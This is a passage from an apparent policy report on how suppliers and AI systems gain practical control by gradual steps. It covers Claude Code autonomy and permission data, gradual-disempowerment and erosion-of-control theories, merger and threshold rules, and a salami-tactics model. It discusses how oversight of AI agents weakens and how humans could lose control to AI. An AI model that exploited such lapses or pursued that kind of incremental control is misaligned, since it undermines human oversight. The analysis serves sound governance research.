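Unlike Johor, which owned the land under the Pedra Branca lighthouse, Ukraine had no title that it could have protected by objecting. Starlink has always belonged to SpaceX, just as the chips that Anthropic rents belong to its suppliers. But by building its operations around Starlink, Ukraine gave SpaceX a say in decisions that used to be Ukraine's own. This was a real but limited transfer of practical control.

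### When the AI system is the one with access

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as editing files or running commands, instead of only answering questions. Its user chooses what it may do without asking. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, and of nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface.

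New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had used it around 750 times, the figure was more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the time Claude Code worked without stopping in the longest 0.1% of cases also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Another possibility is that agents go wrong more often on harder tasks. People who dislike handing over work may also give up early, which would make the remaining users look more trusting than any one person has become.

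Approving each step may not have been much supervision anyway. In March 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Some of those users presumably read each request and found it harmless, while others approved without reading. A user who doesn't read the requests still has a decision point but doesn't use it, and so loses little by turning off the requests.

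This observed growth in permission is not yet control. The user can withdraw permission before the next session or stop the agent mid-task. Replacing the agent means opening a competing product or writing the code by hand, which delays only one piece of work. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample to be irreversible and found signs of human involvement in 73%. However, it used its own model to classify the actions and could not see everything its customers' staff were doing.

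Those answers would change if an agent ran a payments system around the clock and the staff who used to run it had left. The company could still switch it off, but nobody would know how to make the payments. The same setting on the same product can therefore give an agent very different degrees of control, and counting permissions won't reveal the difference.

### Theories of gradual loss

Some researchers expect dependence on AI to spread until humans in general have lost control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore them for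 long.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need for people to do it goes away. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it doesn't tax. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that don't. Young people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes it harder to do without the machines later. Companies that grow rich this way can lobby for laws that make them richer, so political attempts to fix the economy may fail.

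The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps through welfare payments or shares, but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction.

All of this is a forecast. The paper cites labour's share of US income, which has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, to show how much the economy still depends on people. But the figure also means that the central change predicted in the paper had not shown up in the statistics it used. This doesn't refute the argument, since the change is expected to follow from AI that can replace most human workers, but it does make the argument hard to test until rather late.

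*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, the "erosion of control". Managers first let AI write emails, then run projects, and eventually rely on it for whole supply chains that no person could follow. Staff forget how to do the work. By then, turning the systems off would cut off people's livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would, so nobody does it. According to the paper, control passes through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

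On this account, people make many individual decisions but have no occasion to decide on their combined effect. A manager who approves an AI system for invoices is not asked whether the company should be able to survive without AI, just as nobody at NHS England was asked in March 2020 to choose a national data platform. Gabon's failure was different, because it had a single decree to object to and apparently said nothing.

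The passage is also a forecast, and its strongest claim, that dependence becomes irreversible, doesn't follow from the rest. Organisations do replace systems they once could not do without, though slowly, at great expense, and usually after something has gone wrong.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who warn about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. This requires the ability to choose and change goals, and a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. It also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the organisation must work towards roughly the same goals.

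The definition is broader than this report's definition of practical control because it concerns what people can achieve, not who commands a particular system. It helps explain the Starlink outage, when Ukrainian units lost some of their ability to reach their goals but nobody gained what they lost. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it, and that this can happen with systems far less capable than people.

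Because the definition is broad, it can't show on its own that an AI actor has taken anything over. A flood or a strike can also stop an organisation from reaching its goals. The definition is more useful for finding where a customer is weak. NHS England, for instance, sets the goals for its data platform but learns much of what is happening through software that its supplier built.

These theories also do not directly address control by one AI actor. Kulveit and colleagues describe humanity losing influence to a whole economy of competing firms and machines, in which no single company need become dominant. Their mechanisms are still relevant to a single supplier, because lost skills and competitive pressure lengthen the time a customer would need to replace it.

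### Competition, substitutes and open-weight models

The simplest objection is that customers can leave. Anthropic told investors that many of its customers may reduce their use or terminate with little or no notice, and about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn describes a company that must pay its suppliers for years while its customers have no obligation to pay it next month. On this account, the AI company is losing freedom rather than its customers. Anthropic has responded by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make leaving harder.

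However, a right to leave is weaker evidence than people leaving. In a September 2026 survey, 63% of enterprises planned to adopt a new, additional or replacement AI computing platform within 12 months (VentureBeat, *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, 2026). The survey asked about plans and grouped additions with replacements, so it does not show how many enterprises left a supplier. A company that adds a second platform gains an alternative, but it may also become dependent on two suppliers.

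Substitutes exist for chips too. Anthropic has spent years building software that spreads its work across chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so the loss of one type would not stop it. Tunguz (2026) points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment in its latest quarter to the largest cloud companies, which are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. Another $47.5 billion went to buyers who have no such plans and mostly lack an alternative. They include smaller cloud firms that also rely on Nvidia for financing.

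Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers, which leaves capacity for newcomers and for a developer that has lost a supplier. It added that the leading developers' share could become much larger within a few years. If that forecast is right, spare capacity will be scarcer.

The price of using a model with a given level of ability can fall while the price of scarce chips rises. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Falling prices make it cheaper to switch models, so suppliers can't easily exploit their customers, and Anthropic lists having to cut its own prices among its risks. But Anthropic also reported that the $5.0 billion of compute it bought on a short-term basis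 in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts.

Open-weight models may be the best safeguard for customers. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines or any cloud company's, so no developer can withdraw it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. A ministry that lost its AI supplier and switched to an open model would hardly notice that gap in most of its work. But it would still have to connect the new model to its databases, retrain staff and check that pensions still go to the right people, which takes just as long with an open model as with a closed one.

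Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that competition forces firms to give up oversight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI people cannot control is usually bad for business, citing self-driving cars. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept growing. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to adopt AI slowly, only as fast as people and organisations can change, which leaves time to notice problems.

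Their example works because the harm was visible and a regulator could revoke a permit. Dependence on a data platform that works well harms nobody, so customers and regulators have no obvious reason to react. A related reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would ask them how to avoid losing influence. They might, but a firm whose adviser told it to keep expensive human staff would still have to compete with firms that had let theirs go.

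A customer that leaves its AI developer and downloads a free open-weight model still needs chips to run it. Unless it owns enough, it will have to rent them, quite possibly from one of the five companies that own 71% of the world's supply.

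## Which reviews and thresholds gradual growth passes by

No authority had to approve the rise in those five companies' share of the world's AI chips, because buying equipment for one's own use is not a merger. Competition law deliberately does not require approval for this kind of growth, since a regulator that had to approve every new data centre would often hold back the firms that customers liked best.

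Most rules that might stop a supplier from gaining too much influence have a transaction trigger, meaning that a review starts when an event such as a merger or contract award occurs. A few have a threshold trigger, meaning that a review starts when something reaches a measured level, however it got there. Merger rules also contain numbers, usually for turnover or market share, but these only determine which deals are large enough to examine. A company that exceeds them without making a deal faces no merger review.

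### Microsoft and OpenAI: when influence becomes control

Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, four times between 2019 and 2024, and for several years it was the only company allowed to supply OpenAI with computing power. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated whether this amounted to a merger and decided, in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), that it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership.

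In British law, a merger can occur without anyone buying a whole company. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the CMA may step in when one business acquires any of three levels of control over another, or moves up from one level to the next. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the other company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals. The second is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy even without a majority of the votes. The highest is legal control through a controlling interest.

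The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so it looks at the whole relationship, including supply contracts. In AI cases it considers whether a developer depends on a supplier so heavily that the supplier can influence or control the developer's commercial policy. Dependence alone is not enough. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral. But British merger law can recognise control that grows out of dependence, as long as the CMA can identify a change from one level to another.

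| Date | What changed | The CMA's response or finding |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion | It did not investigate, but later concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invested again, and the companies replaced their agreements | Microsoft still had material influence |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invested $10 billion and sent the CMA a briefing note | It did not investigate, because Microsoft's level of control had probably not changed |
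| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days with Microsoft's support | It began investigating in December and found that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven events |
| July 2024 | Microsoft gave up its right, acquired in December 2023, to send a non-voting observer to the board | Microsoft's influence had limits |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors that included Microsoft | OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's money |
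| January 2025 | OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere | OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's computing power |

In 2019 the CMA let Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI pass because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. That was reasonable at the time. But the CMA has only four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counting from completion or from when the important facts become public, whichever is later. When Microsoft acknowledged during the later investigation that it had held material influence since 2019, the CMA was years too late to act on it. The $10 billion investment did not reopen the question because it left Microsoft's level of control unchanged. An authority that lets a small first step pass may therefore be unable to review much larger ones later.

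The International Court of Justice could find that sovereignty over Pedra Branca had passed "by 1980" without naming a day, but the CMA needs a specific date because its four-month period runs from one.

The remaining question was whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control. The companies' internal documents showed that Microsoft used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. Its hold on computing power had also limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it changed its account, listing five critical inputs and giving examples of Microsoft using them as leverage. By then OpenAI had a reason to complain, because it wanted to restructure and said Microsoft had an incentive to exploit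 this.

But OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal. OpenAI also decided for itself which models to develop, found other investors and agreed a deal with Apple. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but could not determine OpenAI's policy.

The CMA judged the partnership "in its current form", and the terms had loosened during the 15 months it spent investigating. It did not decide whether Microsoft had held de facto control earlier, for example in 2023. An authority may therefore never rule on control that a company gains and then loses before the decision. OpenAI's need for more computing power is enough to explain why the terms loosened, so the change does not show that the companies were trying to avoid a ruling.

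The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* gives 4 March 2025 as the formal launch date, one day before the decision, although the CMA had first invited comments in December 2023. Critics quoted by TechRadar, in *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, suspected the government had pressed its regulators to put economic growth first. Microsoft said the partnership promoted competition and innovation. The CMA's reasoning is coherent without a political explanation, but the CMA removed so many confidential details from the published text that outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

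The CMA also said its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the new company. Under British merger law, a stake of that size would normally give an investor material influence, but Microsoft already had that. The stake would affect the CMA's jurisdiction only if it helped give Microsoft de facto control.

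### Inflection: hiring a team counted as a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a small AI developer, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection remained a separate company and kept its chatbot, Pi. The CMA found that this was a merger (*Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, 2024).

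The law covers "enterprises", which it defines as the activities of a business or part of them, so an enterprise need not be a company. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", the staff and rights that any growing firm might acquire. Each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually, and Microsoft's offers did not depend on how many accepted. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so the new staff could use what they knew without being sued.

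The CMA found that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have got by hiring people and buying rights separately, because the team arrived with shared knowledge, established projects and ways of working, and carried on developing consumer AI inside Microsoft. AI technology goes out of date quickly without the people who develop it, so the CMA considered the team the core of the business. The CMA would have found a merger even without the licence.

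The deal also had to meet a size test. The CMA put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of British chatbot use above 25%, with Inflection adding no more than five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of the influence Microsoft had gained over OpenAI in 2019. The CMA could therefore use that influence to bring a later deal within its jurisdiction, even though it was too late to review the influence itself.

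The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competed only weakly. In these two cases, having a clear date mattered more than the amount of money involved. Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI had grown in stages since 2019, while the much smaller Inflection deal was a distinct event in March 2024, and the CMA reached its decision about two weeks before the deadline. If Microsoft had recruited the same people one at a time over five years, the CMA would have found it much harder to show that Microsoft had acquired a working team.

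### How American and European authorities treated similar deals

In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before making large purchases of voting shares or assets, but not before buying non-voting shares. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive.

American authorities can still investigate a deal that nobody had to report to them. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured a deal with the chatbot maker Character.AI to avoid merger review. Google had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Nvidia made a similar agreement with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. In January 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at such deals.

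The Commission's staff published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It described how investors had gained consultation rights and shares of revenue without buying the developers, which had promised to spend much of the money on the investors' clouds. The report identified risks to competition but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In March 2025 the Justice Department, which had won a monopoly case against Google, dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, which would have added a transaction trigger for deals that the ordinary rules miss.

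The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charitable assets and a charity controlled OpenAI. They did not object after OpenAI accepted conditions. They were mainly concerned with protecting the charity and its mission, so their review was not a substitute for a review of Microsoft's influence.

The European Union reviews mergers only where someone gains lasting control, and in 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained such control over OpenAI. The Commission regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, but the deal was too small for automatic review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that states could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

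Some states have since relied on laws that let them call in deals below the usual size limits for review. Italy used its law to call in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and the Commission approved the purchase in December 2024. Nvidia went to court in January 2025 to challenge the Commission's right to take the case. These laws still apply only when there is a deal.

### Rules that add small steps together

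Lawmakers have long known that a buyer can split a purchase into pieces that are each too small to review. Under the EU's merger regulation, two or more acquisitions between the same parties within two years count as a single acquisition made on the date of the last one. A company that buys a competitor's factories one by one within that period must therefore add up their turnover.

The two-year limit would make the rule a poor fit for a relationship like Microsoft's with OpenAI. Microsoft's four investments came 20, 22 and 21 months apart, so any two consecutive investments fit within a two-year period, but no three do. Even if the investments had been joined, the Commission would still have had to find that Microsoft had gained lasting control.

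The Takeover Code, which covers takeovers of British public companies, also requires anyone whose purchases bring their holding to 30% or more of the votes to offer to buy all the other shares. The offer must be in cash, or include a cash alternative, at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the previous 12 months. The other shareholders can then sell at a fair price before someone else takes control.

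Suppose an investor with 24% of the votes buys another 1% each quarter. After the second purchase, it holds 26% and can block any resolution that needs a three-quarters majority. The CMA would probably find material influence at that point, if it had not already. The sixth purchase takes the investor to 30%, so it must bid for the whole company. It therefore cannot reach 31% quietly by buying shares, and many investors in this position stop at 29.9%.

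Now suppose the investor buys nothing. The investor owns 24 million of the company's 100 million shares, and the company buys back and cancels 23 million shares from other people. The investor now owns just over 31% of the remaining 77 million. The Takeover Panel, which applies the Code, would not normally require a bid if the investor was independent of the directors and had not bought shares in expectation of the buyback. The percentage is the same in both examples, but only a purchase by the investor triggers the bid. Shareholders have to authorise the buyback, but they could easily treat it as a question about how to spend the company's cash.

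The 30% rule also counts only voting rights. A cloud company that owns no shares in its customer may still be able to stop the customer's business, and no stock exchange records how that power grows.

### What the EU's thresholds measure

The EU's AI Act has a true threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that the model is not risky despite its size. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

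The count is cumulative, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting up the training. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations at first and another 5 × 10²⁴ later exceeds it. But the count does not rise when more people use the model, so a developer could train one to just below the threshold and supply it to every ministry in Europe without triggering the presumption.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model using other criteria, including how many businesses use it. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This count comes closer to measuring dependence, but it leaves out whether users could switch to another model, so ten hospitals that could not switch count for less than 10,000 businesses that could do so tomorrow.

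The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two tests. It must have either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. One of its services must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper has to make it easier for users to move their data and must not unfairly favour its own products. Once a company becomes a gatekeeper, it must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies, however small.

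Cloud computing is on the Act's list of services, but user numbers are a poor measure of how many people depend on it. A hospital may count as one business user of a cloud even if a million patients rely on it. The Commission had not designated any cloud service when, in November 2025, it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were gatekeepers despite not meeting the numerical tests. It aimed to finish within about a year. At the same time, it began to examine whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing. The Act therefore lets the Commission look beyond the numerical tests, but only after officials decide to open an investigation.

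The EU measures dependence more directly in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts and report them to regulators. European supervisors use these registers to list critical providers, considering how many financial firms use a provider for important functions, how large those firms are, and how hard the provider would be to replace. A provider can therefore be listed as critical because customers have gradually come to rely on it, even if it never acquires another company.

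In November 2025 the supervisors published the first list, which named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect a listed company, demand information and recommend changes. If the company ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their contracts with it. But the list does not limit a provider's growth, and it covers only finance. Supervisors would not count hospitals or ministries that relied just as heavily on the same company.

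### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's self-written safety policy has a threshold that depends on a trend. The policy applies extra measures once AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it if it observes or expects one year of progress equal to two years at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

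On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because a company's pace of research can meet the threshold even if no single model does.

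A rule that waited for proof would probably apply too late, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's figures from the summer and found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the doubling that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that a separate METR assessment published the same day estimated progress to be about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly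 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when the range is so wide.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic to a large degree, because it wrote the rule, collected the data and decided when it had crossed the threshold. It let METR see much of the evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the forecast.

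Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from both people and AI systems inside the company. It also plans to do more security research and test more thoroughly whether its models behave as intended, and it will report on its progress. It has not committed to following its stricter recommendations for the whole industry if other companies do not. Crossing the threshold does not give customers or regulators the power to refuse the next model.

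The threshold measures how fast research is moving, not who controls it, though the two could be connected. Anthropic's filing warns that as AI does more of the company's work, some of the company's processes may become difficult for people to understand and control. In that case, Claude would be the AI actor and Anthropic would be the party losing control.

### The Pentagon acted without a deal or a threshold

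A government can also restrict a supplier on its own judgement. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides later disagreed about how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

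According to Press Rundown, the Pentagon concluded that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk. An army has good reason to worry when a supplier can change or restrict a system the army uses, as Ukraine learned when SpaceX refused to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea.

Anthropic says the government punished it for refusing a demand. In its court petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it objects that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

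In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that a separate designation, made under another law, was unlawful. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds for its conclusion. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably do so, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

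The Pentagon could make the designation without waiting for a merger or showing that Claude did a certain share of its work. This lets a government act while it can still manage without the supplier. But without a measured standard, a court or the supplier cannot easily tell a response to dangerous dependence from retaliation in a contract dispute. A disagreement about terms prompted this designation, so a supplier that never refused anything might have become far more deeply embedded without being designated.

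### Which growth escapes which rules

| How influence grows | Rules it can escape | Rule most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company buys more chips | Merger control | The Digital Markets Act, if the Commission designates its cloud service |
| An investor adds to an existing stake | UK merger control, unless its level of control rises | The 30% bid rule, if it buys votes in a company under the Code |
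| A company hires a developer's team and licenses its technology | US advance notice, depending on the terms | UK merger control, if the deal is large enough |
| A model gains users without further training | The AI Act's computing threshold | Designation by the Commission because of the model's reach |
| A customer gives more work to an existing supplier | Merger control and the AI Act's computing threshold | The critical-provider list, if the customer is a financial firm |
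| AI takes over more of a developer's own research | Merger control and the EU's critical-provider list | The developer's own threshold, if it has one |

The fifth row describes most of the dependence in the previous section. NHS England made a decision about Palantir's work whenever a contract came up for award or extension. Between those dates, hospitals could build more of their daily work around the software without triggering any of these rules. If the hospitals were banks, they would have to report which suppliers their important functions relied on and how hard those suppliers would be to replace.

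## Why those affected may not object in time

Where no rule requires a review, a hospital or ministry can still tell its supplier to stop. Often it says nothing, and the supplier takes a series of small steps that the customer would have refused as a single proposal.

### Salami tactics

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about at that depth, then goes slightly deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Each step is very close to one they have just let pass.

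Schelling was writing about the Cold War, when each side had promised to resist the other. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, but usually nobody knows exactly how serious a trespass must be before such a promise applies. An opponent can test the limit with a small trespass, call it an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise repeat it on a larger scale.

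Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have cut off his rivals like slices of salami. Maass defines salami tactics as repeated, limited *faits accomplis*, each too small to provoke major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one state makes without another's consent, so that the other must either accept it or start a fight to undo it.

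The United States took Florida from Spain in this way. President James Madison sent agents to stir up local revolts, annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810 and took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, and Spain ceded Florida by treaty the next year. The Spanish had noticed what was happening and called American conduct "Machiavellian". But their empire was collapsing elsewhere in the Americas, and Florida was not worth a war to them.

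Small seizures of this kind are common. States gained territory 112 times by fait accompli and 13 times by threat between 1918 and 2016, according to the political scientist Dan Altman's counts, reported in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory*. Altman has since compiled 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), and found that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small ones have persisted. He also found that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. Schelling likewise warned that salami tactics can fail, and thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba before the missile crisis of 1962. Altman counted individual land grabs, so his figures do not show how often a long series of them succeeds.

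Maass says a state "acquiesces" whenever it decides not to retaliate, which is much broader than the legal meaning. In 2014 Ukraine's interim government told its forces in Crimea not to resist, but Ukraine never accepted the loss. For practical control, an objection matters only if it stops the other side, which is harder than sending a diplomatic note.

Maass also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. But a supplier and its customer usually both gain, and the supplier may have no plan beyond the next sale. The customer can still reason as Spain did, and some arithmetic shows when this happens.

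### Twenty small steps

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier's role in an organisation grows in twenty steps. With each step the organisation loses 2 units of money, freedom or anything else it values, or 40 in total. An objection would lose it 3 units, because objecting takes up lawyers' and staff time and annoys the supplier.

If an objection stops only one step, it costs the organisation 3 and saves it 2. Objecting to all twenty steps would cost 60 and staying silent would cost 40, so the organisation stays silent even if it can see the whole series coming. This assumes that the organisation has to fight each step separately, like a customer that can dispute one software update at a time but not the supplier's general direction.

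Now suppose that one objection stops the whole series. Let *p* be the chance that, without an objection, the series would run to the end, and assume that otherwise it would stop after the first step. Objecting at the first step then saves 40 with probability *p* and 2 with probability 1 − *p*. It pays when

40*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3,

which simplifies to 38*p* > 1, or a chance of more than about 2.6%. An organisation that sees even a one-in-thirty chance of the full series should object immediately. In this version it stays silent only if it thinks the series very unlikely, or never thinks of the first step as part of a series.

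This example is a special case of the model in Maass's appendix, where the rival accepts a fait accompli when *r* > *v*(*i* + *x*). Here *r* is what the rival loses by retaliating, *v* is the chance that retaliation reverses the change, *i* is the rival's loss now and *x* is the loss it expects later. The example sets *r* at 3, *i* at 2 and *x* at 38*p*, where *p* is the chance of the full series. It also sets *v* at 1, so objections always work. If they worked only half the time, objecting would be worthwhile only if the organisation put the chance of the full series above about 10.5%. If they worked less than 7.5% of the time, objecting would not be worthwhile even if the full series were certain.

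The longer the organisation waits, the less it can save by objecting, and the more it may cost to stop, because it has to undo what it has already built around the supplier. Suppose this reversal cost is 0.1 times the square of the step number, so it rises from 0.1 at step 1 to 40 at step 20. The organisation pays it on top of the 3 for objecting, and doesn't recover its earlier losses. The last two columns of the table show how likely it must be that the series will run to the end for an objection to be worthwhile.

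| Step | Loss still to come if the series continues | Chance needed, no cost of reversal | Chance needed, rising cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 22 | 5% | 55% |
| 12 | 18 | 6.3% | 96.3% |
| 13 | 16 | 7.1% | Objecting never pays |
| 19 | 4 | 50% | Objecting never pays |
| 20 | 2 | Objecting never pays | Objecting never pays |

An organisation learns more about where the series is heading as the steps add up. If reversal costs nothing, this usually helps, since someone who has watched nine steps will probably put the chance of more above 5%. If the cost of reversal rises, the organisation must be nearly certain of further steps by step 12 to justify objecting, and from step 13 even certainty is not enough. In this version, the organisation stays silent because it is waiting for proof while the cost of leaving goes up.

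Some evidence from medicine suggests that adopting AI can become harder to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. A hospital that switched such a system off might therefore be worse off for a while than if it had never bought it. But this was an observational study, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

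The squared term in the model is only an illustration. The cost of leaving could also fall, for instance if someone releases a good open-weight AI model that the organisation can run itself. Waiting would then be less dangerous.

### When many people share the loss

Suppose one objection would stop the series, everyone knows the series is coming, and there is no cost of reversal, but this time twenty parties share the loss equally. Each loses 0.1 per step and 2 in total, so none will pay 3 to object alone, even though together they lose 40. If they could split the cost of one objection, each would pay 0.15 to avoid losing 2, but without a way to split it, they stay silent.

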